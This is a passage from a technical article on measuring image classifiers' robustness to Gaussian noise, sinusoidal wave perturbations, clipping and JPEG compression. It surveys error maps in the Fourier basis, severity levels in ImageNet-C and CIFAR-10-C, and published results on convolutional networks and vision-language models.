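| 0.100 | 25.5 | 5.54 | 0.37 | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| 0.250 | 63.8 | 13.86 | 0.92 | 0.433 | 0.354 |
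| 0.354 | 90.2 | 19.60 | 1.30 | 0.612 | 0.500 |

The second row matches a common limit in adversarial tests, which allow an attacker to change each component by at most 8/255, or 0.031. The longest permitted perturbations change every component by this limit and have length (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is 3.2 times as long, and about three-quarters of its components exceed the limit.

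Even so, a classifier that withstands this noise may fail under the attack, because the attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation.

### When the shape of the distribution matters

Consider a classifier that decides between two labels by the sign of a linear score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Adding noise δ to the input of a linear classifier with weights w changes its score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If the components of δ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², this change has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If there are also many components and no weight dominates, the central limit theorem implies that the change is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each component. Under these conditions, Gaussian, uniform and sine noise of equal RMS size cause errors at almost the same rate.

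The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the sum can depart from a normal distribution. For 3,072 equal weights and the random-phase sine term, the error rate differs from the error rate under Gaussian noise by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The actual difference is much smaller because the sine term is symmetric.

With few inputs, the shape of the noise distribution can determine the test result. Suppose the decision boundary is 2σ from the original input and all weights are equal. Gaussian noise crosses the boundary in 2.3% of cases, regardless of the number of inputs. Sinusoidal noise with A = σ√2 never crosses it with one input, because its largest value is 1.41σ. With two inputs, it can only touch the boundary, when both components are at their peak. With four, it crosses in about 2.2% of cases, close to the Gaussian rate.

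The sine term can also be more harmful than the Gaussian term. With one input, a boundary at 1.2σ and both terms at RMS size σ, sine noise causes errors in 17.7% of cases and Gaussian noise in 11.5%, because many of the sine's values lie near its peak. Yang and colleagues' XOR task has only two varying inputs, so equal RMS size would not have made their two terms equivalent. A classifier with thousands of inputs behaves the same way if it relies on only one or two of them.

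Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied this dependence on the weights. They scale up a noise distribution until the label changes with probability ε, then compare that scale with the distance to the decision boundary. One of their examples is a classifier that uses only the first component of its input. Uniform noise between −a and a can't change the label until a exceeds the distance to the boundary, whereas Gaussian noise can change it at any scale.

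Their result for Gaussian noise also covers components that are correlated. A covariance matrix Σ describes such noise: its diagonal holds the variances of the components, and its other entries show how they vary together. With the total variance fixed at 1, the scale needed to change the label is roughly the distance to the boundary multiplied by

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

For ε = 0.01, the theorem puts the required scale between 0.33 and 1.10 times this product. For a linear classifier with two labels, the exact factor is 1/2.33, or 0.43, because a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean in 1% of cases.

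The denominator measures how much of the noise lies along the direction that affects the classifier's score. In an extreme case, the noise shifts all 3,072 components by the same random amount, as a change in overall brightness does. If σ is 0.1 for each component and the weights are equal with ‖w‖₂ = 1, the RMS change in the score is 0.1 for independent noise and 5.54 for the shared shift. If the weights instead add up to zero, the shared shift has no effect. These effects differ even though both kinds of noise have the same RMS size, so equal RMS size makes distributions comparable only if the components are independent. Noise limited to one band of spatial frequencies is also correlated, and the central-limit argument does not make it equivalent to white noise.

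Franceschi and colleagues extend their results to neural networks by assuming that the boundary near an image lies between two parallel planes. The direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point nearest the image then replaces w. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of image classifiers looked nearly flat, and the predicted noise levels agreed well with the measured ones. Different noise distributions should therefore be approximately equivalent for large image classifiers, but a tester can check this with little computation by running Gaussian and sine noise at the same RMS size.

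Preble and colleagues provide evidence that correlations in the noise matter in a neural network, though they added the noise to the network's internal activations during training rather than to its inputs. They changed only the correlations and held the variance per component constant. On strongly blurred images, the network scored 64% when the noise had the same correlations as the changes that motion blur causes, 29% when the noise was independent, and 30% when no noise was added.

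Comparisons between kinds of noise often change both the size of the noise and the shape of its distribution. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a study of how neural networks represent classes internally, reports that an image classifier scored 91.5% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 but only 62.0% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 10% of the pixels black or white. Athreya and Rosen suggest that abrupt, high-contrast changes are especially disruptive. But on a 0–1 scale, this salt-and-pepper noise has an RMS size of 0.16 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.22 for a black or white one. If their σ refers to the same scale, the salt-and-pepper noise was about twice as large as the Gaussian noise, and some of the difference in scores may come from size alone.

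### How clipping changes the noise

Clipping gives the noise a mean that depends on the brightness of the pixel. At a black pixel, every negative draw becomes zero and every positive draw survives. The average change is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

Clipping Gaussian noise to the pixel range of 0 to 1 brightens black pixels and darkens white ones by an average of 0.4σ. At σ = 0.1, this is 0.04, or about ten levels on the 0–255 scale. The average shift falls to 0.08σ for a pixel one standard deviation above black and to less than 0.01σ for a pixel two standard deviations above.

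Strong clipped noise lowers an image's contrast and makes it grainy, and either change may cause a classifier to fail. To separate the two effects, a tester can replace each pixel with its average value after noise and clipping, which changes the contrast without adding grain. If the classifier also fails on these images, the grain is not the main cause.

Clipping also shortens the perturbation. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528 values, the length without clipping would be σ√d ≈ 147. Clipping reduces it to about 123 if every pixel is mid-grey and to about 103 if every pixel is black or white. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports an average of 99.3 for the published images, a third less than σ√d. Comparisons between noise and an attack of a given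 length should therefore use the perturbation's length after clipping.

The same work's distorted images had an average length of only 58.8 but reduced accuracy more than the ImageNet-C images did, which shows that length does not determine how much accuracy falls.

### How file compression changes the noise

The published length of 99.3 is slightly below the range that clipping can explain. The rest of the reduction probably comes from compression. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which white noise largely consists of.

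Testing on saved JPEG files instead of adding the noise in memory can determine the result of a test, even though a person can hardly see the difference between the images. Ford and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest severity level. The network scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and passed the image directly to it, but 10% on the published JPEG files.

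Most of this loss is specific to training on noise. Averaged over the five severity levels, a network trained only on clean images scored 40.3% on images kept in memory and 36.6% on the JPEG files. The network trained on noise scored 67.5% and 40.3%, so its advantage fell from 27 points to less than 4. This is plausibly because it had learned to ignore independent noise in each pixel, and compression had made the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated.

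A copy of the ImageNet-C instructions on ecosyste.ms strongly recommends using the JPEG files instead of adding noise in memory, so that everyone tests on identical images. This is a sound reason for a public ranking, but a tester who wants to measure the effect of Gaussian noise without JPEG compression should add it in memory with a fixed random seed, which is just as reproducible. CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent set of small images, serves both purposes because its files store the pixel values uncompressed.

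### Severity levels and sweeps

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C offer each corruption at five severity levels. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the download page for the small images, explains that the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 severity 5. The level numbers do not stand for fixed amounts of noise. These are the values of σ in the code in yamle, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the lengths they imply before clipping:

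| Severity | σ, images up to 32 pixels wide | Length at 32 × 32 | σ, 64 pixels wide | σ, larger images | Length at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 147 |

The strongest noise for small images has a lower σ than the second level for large ones because each part of an object covers fewer pixels in a small image. A wheel that is 4 pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image is 28 pixels wide at 224 × 224. Averaging over the larger wheel reduces independent noise seven times more. The large wheel's overall brightness is therefore as uncertain at σ = 0.7 as the small wheel's is at σ = 0.1, although fine details do not benefit from this averaging.

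The effect of noise also depends on whether it is added before or after an image is resized. Many classifiers enlarge a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 before processing it. Noise added before the enlargement spreads over blocks of pixels and is harder to average away than noise of the same σ added afterwards. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that robustness on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

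A single noise level can be too weak to reveal a difference or so strong that every classifier fails. Ford and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with noise of a given σ and tested each network at the same σ. Accuracy was 96.0% at σ = 0.00625, 94.8% at 0.025, 90.4% at 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. A test at 0.025 alone would have missed nearly all of this decline.

The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse as the noise gets stronger. On clean ImageNet photographs, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 75.9% and the one trained with noise at σ = 0.4 scored 74.2%. On noisy photographs, the noise-trained network scored far higher. A test at a single σ would show only one of these rankings.

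*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* combines the five levels into one score by summing a classifier's error rates and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has a score of 80, meaning that it made 80% as many errors as AlexNet. Part of this improvement comes from ResNet-50's lower error rate on clean images, which was 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. A second score subtracts each network's clean error rate before summing. By that measure, averaged over all 15 corruptions, the newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet.

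Recent studies differ on which severity levels to use. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) used only severity 5, following earlier work. *SwordBench* (2026) excluded severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. It found that Gaussian noise noticeably reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-text model, from severity 3 onwards. Severity 5 may still be useful for comparing methods, as long as the resulting accuracy is not taken as performance on recognisable images.

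A tester can avoid choosing a single σ by running a sweep, which repeats the test at several values. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, compared ways of choosing levels of JPEG compression. Five equally spaced strengths were about as good as 20 random ones at capturing how far a model's internal description of an image moved. That measure depends on the extremes of the range, whereas an accuracy curve may need additional levels where it is steepest.

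A sweep should include σ = 0 and extend far enough for accuracy to fall clearly. For the random-phase sine term, the matching amplitudes are √2 times the values of σ. The tester can report the σ at which accuracy drops below a chosen value. Ford and colleagues similarly record, for individual images, the σ at which 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified.

### Results on recent models

Athreya and Rosen tested two classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, which combines information from neighbouring pixels layer by layer, fell from 89.5% to 63.0%. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. The test used 200 images, so the transformer's drop was nine images. The ResNet's drop was 53 images, which is too many to be chance.

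The gap may not be due to architecture alone. The two networks were trained differently, and the description of the noise does not give the pixel scale for σ. Liu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between transformers and ResNets of similar size with the same kind of training. Across nine common image changes, including Gaussian noise, the transformers' internal representations of the images changed less. Both experiments favour transformers, but neither shows that the advantage is always as large as 22 points.

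Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tolerate stronger noise on larger images. *Mind the Spike* (2026) tested several families of these models at σ = 0.45, which is above the highest ImageNet-C level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at σ = 0.45 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.5 | 79.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.5 | 79.0 | 9.5 |
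| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.5 | 78.5 | 11.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 84.5 | 70.5 | 14.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.5 | 72.0 | 13.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 85.5 | 64.0 | 21.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 85.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 90.0 | 79.0 | 11.0 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and InternVL3.5-38B lost slightly more than the 4B version. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test items and a standard error of about three points, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

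Other measurements also show moderate losses. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, a vision-language model, using CLIP to process images, on questions about photographs. At severity 5, noise lowered its score from 61.9 to 57.4. The score of a version trained to reconstruct damaged internal image features fell from 63.5 to 60.4. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests this is because their huge training sets already contain many corrupted images, but it lists Gaussian noise among the corruptions that affect them more.

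The loss of accuracy also depends on how the tester obtains an answer from the model. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL with salt-and-pepper noise on 15% of the pixels. On one dataset, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 8 points, from 74.0% to 65.6%. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's internal image features fell by about 14 points, from 85.6% to 71.8%. Multiple-choice questions can hide some of the damage because a model that cannot identify an object precisely may still rule out the wrong options.

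Some of these models lose more accuracy to other corruptions than to Gaussian noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranked corruptions by how much they reduced accuracy on a set of difficult university-level questions with images. For Gemma3-12B and InternVL3.5-4B, random noise was not among the five worst corruptions at any of three severity levels. At the highest level, zoom blur lowered their accuracy by 9.9 and 11.1 points, respectively. A developer who tested these two models only with Gaussian noise would have missed their largest losses.

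## Testing one frequency at a time with sinusoidal waves

Gaussian noise and the random-phase sine term spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, so a tester cannot tell from accuracy under either one which frequencies cause a classifier's errors. A wave perturbation puts all its energy into a single frequency. By testing waves of different frequencies, a tester can find out whether the classifier fails on broad shading, medium-sized stripes or pixel-scale texture.

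### A wave on an image grid

Take one colour channel of an image with n × n pixels, or N = n² in total. A wave perturbation has this value at pixel (x, y):

U(i, j)[x, y] = a · cos( 2π(ix + jy)/n − φ )

Here i and j are the whole numbers of cycles across the width and height of the image, and the phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. On a 32 × 32 grid, i = 4 and j = 0 give vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. With i = 3 and j = 4, the stripes are slanted and repeat every 32/5 = 6.4 pixels. The highest-frequency horizontal wave has 16 cycles and alternates from one pixel to the next.

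*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines the same pattern through the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The pattern, U(i, j), is real-valued with ℓ2 norm 1, and its transform is zero everywhere except at the point (i, j) and its mirror image. The pattern needs both points because the transform uses complex waves, and the imaginary parts of a mirrored pair cancel. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) gives the explicit cosine formula, with φ = π/4, and states that the two definitions are equivalent.

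The square of a cosine averages 1/2 over a whole number of cycles, so a wave of height a has squared norm Na²/2, and unit norm requires a = √(2/N). Four patterns on an even-sized grid are exceptions: the constant pattern and the three that only alternate in sign from pixel to pixel. With φ = π/4, every component of these four has absolute value 1/√N.

Because of the mirror symmetry, the 1,024 points of a 32 × 32 grid give only 514 different patterns. The formula also works for a recording if the tester drops j. A 50 Hz hum in a ten-second recording has i = 500.

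### Making an error map

Yin and colleagues add the wave to an image X as follows:

X̃ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

The norm v sets the strength of the wave. The sign r is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and changing it swaps the light and dark stripes. Each colour channel gets its own random sign, so the stripes are usually coloured. The full test has three steps:

1. Fix v and a set of labelled test images.
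2. For one pair (i, j), add the wave to every image, clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, and measure the classifier's error rate.
3. Enter that error rate at position (i, j) on a map, and repeat for the other pairs.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 images per frequency. At a 50% error rate, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a single bright point on the map is much weaker evidence than a patch of them. For ImageNet, they used the whole validation set of 50,000 photographs and mapped only the 63 × 63 points closest to zero frequency. Even this reduced map covers 1,985 different waves and requires about 99 million classifications.

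A map's average summarizes it poorly because most of its points represent middle and high frequencies. On a 32 × 32 grid, only 19% of the points lie within eight cycles of zero. Soklaski and colleagues allow for this when they train on waves by first drawing the wave's frequency, with every frequency equally likely, instead of drawing a point from the grid.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives similar information with less computation, because it takes one gradient per image instead of hundreds of test runs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) take the Fourier transform of this gradient and record the share of its power at each distance from zero frequency. They prove that the transformed gradient is exactly the gradient with respect to the image's wave components. However, the method describes only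 very small perturbations, and because it records shares rather than total power, two networks with the same shares may differ greatly in how easily they fail.

### Converting the norm to a peak height

A wave with norm v has amplitude

A = v √(2/N)

On CIFAR-10, N is 1,024, so the norm of 4 that Yin and colleagues chose gives A = 0.177, or 45/255. On ImageNet, N is 50,176, so their norm of 15.7 gives A = 0.099, or 25/255. The ImageNet wave is therefore fainter, despite its larger norm.

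These figures depend on applying the norm to each colour channel separately. Soklaski and colleagues state that they scale U to the chosen norm and then add it to every channel. The perturbation of the whole colour image therefore has a norm √3 times as large, 6.9 on CIFAR-10 and 27.2 on ImageNet. If v were the norm of the whole perturbation, the peak heights would be only 26/255 and 15/255.

The waves have an RMS size of v/√N, which is 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.070 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value is above the strongest Gaussian noise setting in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.10), while the ImageNet value is below the weakest setting in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08).

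### Why convolutional networks respond to waves

A convolutional layer computes each output as a weighted sum of a small patch of its input, with the same weights at every position. Suppose that a one-dimensional layer has the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and that its input is the wave cos(ωx). The output at position x is

¼ cos(ω(x − 1)) + ½ cos(ωx) + ¼ cos(ω(x + 1)) = (½ + ½ cos ω) · cos(ωx)

The output is the same wave multiplied by a gain that depends only on its frequency. The gain is 1 for a constant input (ω = 0), ½ for a wave that repeats every four pixels, and 0 for one that alternates from pixel to pixel (ω = π). Making the outer weights negative reverses this order. Asymmetric weights also shift the wave sideways but do not change its frequency.

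Tsuzuku and Sato extend this property to a whole network, at first without activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers:

1. They assume that convolution is circular, so a patch that extends past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. Every wave then passes through a layer with only a gain and a shift. In matrix terms, a convolution with one input and one output channel is diagonal in the Fourier basis.
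2. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix of gains from input channels to output channels. No entry connects one frequency to another.
3. Stacking layers multiplies these small matrices, separately for each frequency.
4. The most sensitive direction of the network is the input of a given ℓ2 norm that changes its output most. Because the network splits into one small matrix per frequency, this direction can always be a single wave with a fixed weight for each colour channel.

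The result still holds for networks with normalisation layers, which only rescale channels once training is over, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It needs a correction for layers that keep only every s-th pixel. On a row of 8 pixels, waves with one and five cycles have identical values at every second pixel, so they become indistinguishable after a layer that keeps only those pixels. The most sensitive direction is then a combination of up to s² waves that become indistinguishable in this way. The same applies to average pooling, which replaces a patch with its mean.

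The third step of the argument fails because activation functions spread energy from one frequency to others. The common ReLU function, for example, sets negative values to zero. Applied to a cosine, it produces the original wave at half its amplitude, a constant equal to the original amplitude divided by π, and waves at even multiples of the original frequency.

This mixing may also explain how a wave can change a label. Many networks average their last layer of features over all positions before choosing a class. In a linear network that keeps every pixel, a wave would average to zero and not affect the answer, however much it had disturbed earlier layers. ReLU adds a constant part, which averaging does not remove. Tsuzuku and Sato claim only that waves should strongly disturb a network's internal values, and they leave the effect on labels to experiments.

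Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, is also non-linear. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that this explains why LeNet and DenseNet networks were less sensitive to waves on small images. That is doubtful because VGG networks, which normally use max-pooling too, were among the most sensitive.

### One fixed wave against random noise

On CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and Sato limited each perturbation to 10/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and chose the worst frequency for each network. The wave changed between 51% and 82% of the labels, depending on the network, while random noise under the same limit changed 5–8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the wave changed 72–96% and the noise changed 13–26%.

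The effect did not appear for every dataset and network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, waves three times as high changed fewer than 1% of the labels for three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that this dataset is easier. On photographs of house numbers, neither noise nor waves changed the VGG network's labels (0.0% for both), while waves changed more than half of the labels for the other networks. The VGG network may be robust, but a network that failed to train and always gave the same answer would also score 0.0%. Reporting accuracy next to the fool ratio would distinguish the two cases.

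Two comparisons support the convolution explanation. Multilayer perceptrons, which have a separate weight from each input to each first-layer unit, mostly lacked the weak spots that convolutional networks had on the same images. Changing a single pixel by as much as the brightness scale allows had almost no effect on the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, this change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.73 over three channels, compared with 1.54 for the wave, so concentrating energy in one frequency matters more than concentrating it in general.

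For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato picked one frequency from the average of four networks' maps and used the same wave for every network and every photograph. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed. For each network, the universal perturbation is the best one available from *Universal adversarial perturbations*.

| Perturbation and ℓ∞ limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
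|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| One wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| One wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, noise changed 8–12% of the labels and the wave changed 35–50%. The wave has a slight advantage at the same ℓ∞ limit A because its RMS size is A/√2, compared with A/√3 for noise drawn uniformly between −A and A. This difference in RMS size cannot explain the gap, because noise with a limit of 20/255 changed less than half as many labels as the 10/255 wave, even though its RMS size was 63% larger.

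The universal perturbations did better than the wave but took far more work to make. Each one requires training photographs, a network to optimise against, and adjustments to all 150,528 values of a colour image, while the wave has only two adjustable numbers.

### Searching for the worst frequency

Selecting the worst frequency on a map is a small search that uses only the labels the classifier returns, not its weights or gradients. The test therefore falls between random noise, which involves no search, and an adversarial attack, which searches every direction for each image separately.

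A tester can start with a coarse grid of frequencies and refine it around the highest error rates, because networks respond similarly to similar frequencies. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters has only nine weights between one input and one output channel, too few for its gain to peak sharply at one frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato trained such layers to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave on a 32 × 32 grid, and found that they also responded strongly to neighbouring waves.

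To measure how much searching for the worst frequency raises the error rate, Soklaski and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on all waves and recorded both the mean error rate and the error rate at the worst frequency. They trained one network normally and another on images altered by AugMix, which blends several randomly processed versions of each picture. The alterations included waves of norm up to 2.

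| Norm per channel | Peak height | Ordinary: mean error (%) | Ordinary: worst error (%) | Trained on waves: mean error (%) | Trained on waves: worst error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/255 | 24 | 83 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 23/255 | 46 | 88 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 34/255 | 60 | 90 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 | 45/255 | 68 | 90 | 19 | 44 |

At the lowest strength, the ordinary network is still correct about three times out of four with an average wave, but the worst wave raises its error rate almost to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Reporting only the mean hides most of this weakness.

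The network trained on waves did much better, even with a phase that Soklaski and colleagues left out of its training and at strengths beyond the training range. AugMix without waves still had a worst error of 83% at norm 2, so most of the improvement comes from the waves. Adding waves to AugMix helped less against other disturbances, lowering the mean error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9%. Low values in an error map are therefore weaker evidence of general robustness if the developer trained the network on waves.

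In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the most damaging waves at norm 15.7 reduced accuracy to below 30%. Their ordinary network averaged 45% accuracy over the five levels of Gaussian noise, most of which are much stronger than these waves. At norm 24, or a peak height of 39/255, some waves reduced accuracy to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures.

### How training shifts errors between low and high frequencies

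Yin and colleagues made error maps for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation, with σ up to 0.1, and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. ImageNet networks with ordinary training differed in the same way from those with Gaussian augmentation.

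A second experiment used band-limited noise, which contains a range of frequencies instead of one. Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise for each colour channel, removed all frequencies outside a square of chosen width on the map, and rescaled the result to norm 8. Filtering removes energy, so without rescaling, a narrow band would look harmless only because the noise was weaker.

Noise from a square of width 3 around zero frequency contains only changes in overall brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors on this noise as either of the other two, but they did far better than it on high-frequency noise.

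White noise has the same average energy at every frequency, whereas most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse structure. This helps if a disturbance affects fine detail, but it makes the network more vulnerable to changes in coarse structure.

The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severity levels, show the drawback of this. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that earlier researchers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to avoid training on the test corruptions.

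| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Gaussian augmentation (%) | Adversarial training (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Lower contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% but cut it on low-contrast images from 82% to 57%. A tester who used only random noise would have seen the large gain but missed the loss. The average improvement over all 15 corruptions also depends on how it is calculated. Mean accuracy rose by six points, but when each error rate is divided by the ordinary network's error rate on the same corruption, the mean fell by only 2%. This measure gives great weight to the errors on low-contrast images, which more than doubled.

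Yin and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly, which is stronger evidence than comparing training methods. They put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from every image in training and testing. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on shot noise, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. The filter reproduced the direction of the trade-off without adding noise or using an attack.

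AutoAugment shows that the trade-off is not inevitable. It beat ordinary training on all but one of the 15 corruptions, probably because its transformations are more varied than a single kind of noise.

The sensitivity to high frequencies also comes partly from the images themselves. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on photographs stripped of nearly everything except high-frequency detail that people can hardly see, and the networks still reached more than 50% accuracy. Fine detail is therefore useful for classification, and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using it. This complements Tsuzuku and Sato's structural argument, which explains why single waves are effective but not which ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

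### Matching a corruption's spectrum

If frequency alone determined the effect of a disturbance, training on noise with the spectrum of fog should help a network classify foggy images. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how much the fog corruption changes each frequency on average. They then trained a network on "fog noise", a sum of waves with independent random strengths that match those averages.

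The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the weakest level and from 74% to 46% at the strongest.

Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a photograph's content that a network cannot learn to ignore them as it can high ones. Another possible reason is that a spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Fog forms connected patches and reduces the contrast of the scene, whereas independent random waves do neither. A low error rate at each separate frequency therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on a corruption that combines them.

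### The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

Several proposed defences remove high frequencies from an image, for example through JPEG compression, on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are mainly fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking networks with projected gradient descent (PGD) and averaging the spectra of the successful perturbations. PGD repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, then brings it back within the permitted distance of the original.

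For the network with ordinary training, the perturbations were spread across all frequencies, with more high-frequency energy than photographs have. For the adversarially trained network, they were concentrated at low frequencies. The ordinary network's error map also shows weaknesses at most lower frequencies, so if a filter removes the high frequencies, an attacker can search the lower ones instead.

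Tsuzuku and Sato reached a similar conclusion with a one-step gradient attack. The energy of its perturbations lay mostly at the frequencies where their maps showed high fool ratios, and these frequencies differed between datasets and architectures.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) made the most direct test in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They restricted a PGD attack on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B to one frequency band at a time, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 79% of 400 questions with low frequencies only, 82% with high frequencies only, and 81% without a restriction. These differences are too small to be meaningful with 400 questions. Blocking either band would leave the attack nearly as successful.

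Adversarial training changes how a model handles frequencies. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the image-text model CLIP with a version fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The first layer of the fine-tuned version amplified low frequencies and suppressed high ones. When they transplanted only this layer into ordinary CLIP, measured robustness to an attack limited to 4/255 rose from 0% to 55%. The transplanted layer may also differ from the original in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that filtering alone produced the gain.

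### Comparing published error maps

Yin and colleagues put low frequencies at the centre of their error maps and high ones towards the edges, while Tsuzuku and Sato put high frequencies at the centre. A bright centre would therefore mean errors on low frequencies in one paper and on high frequencies in the other. The difference comes from how software stores a Fourier transform. Zero frequency is at index 0, in a corner, and the highest frequency is at index n/2, in the middle. Many programs shift the result to put zero frequency at the centre, as Yin and colleagues did.

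The two papers' written conclusions about ImageNet also seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues describe an ordinary network as highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while Tsuzuku and Sato found networks sensitive to low and middle frequencies but relatively robust to high ones.

Differences in the frequency ranges explain most of this disagreement. The main ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues ends at 31 cycles per image in each direction, while a 224-pixel image can hold waves of up to 112 cycles. The highest frequencies on that map are therefore in the lower third of the full range. Yin and colleagues also made a full map with much stronger waves, of norm 40, and found error rates of at least 95% in a large area around the centre. This fits the finding that low and middle frequencies cause the most errors.

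The papers also used different test settings. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to all three channels, which produces grey stripes, and plotted the share of images whose predicted label changed. Yin and colleagues chose the sign of each channel at random and plotted the error rate. Readers can therefore compare two maps only if both papers state the norm, how colour was treated, the quantity plotted and the position of zero frequency.

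### Frequency tests of multimodal models

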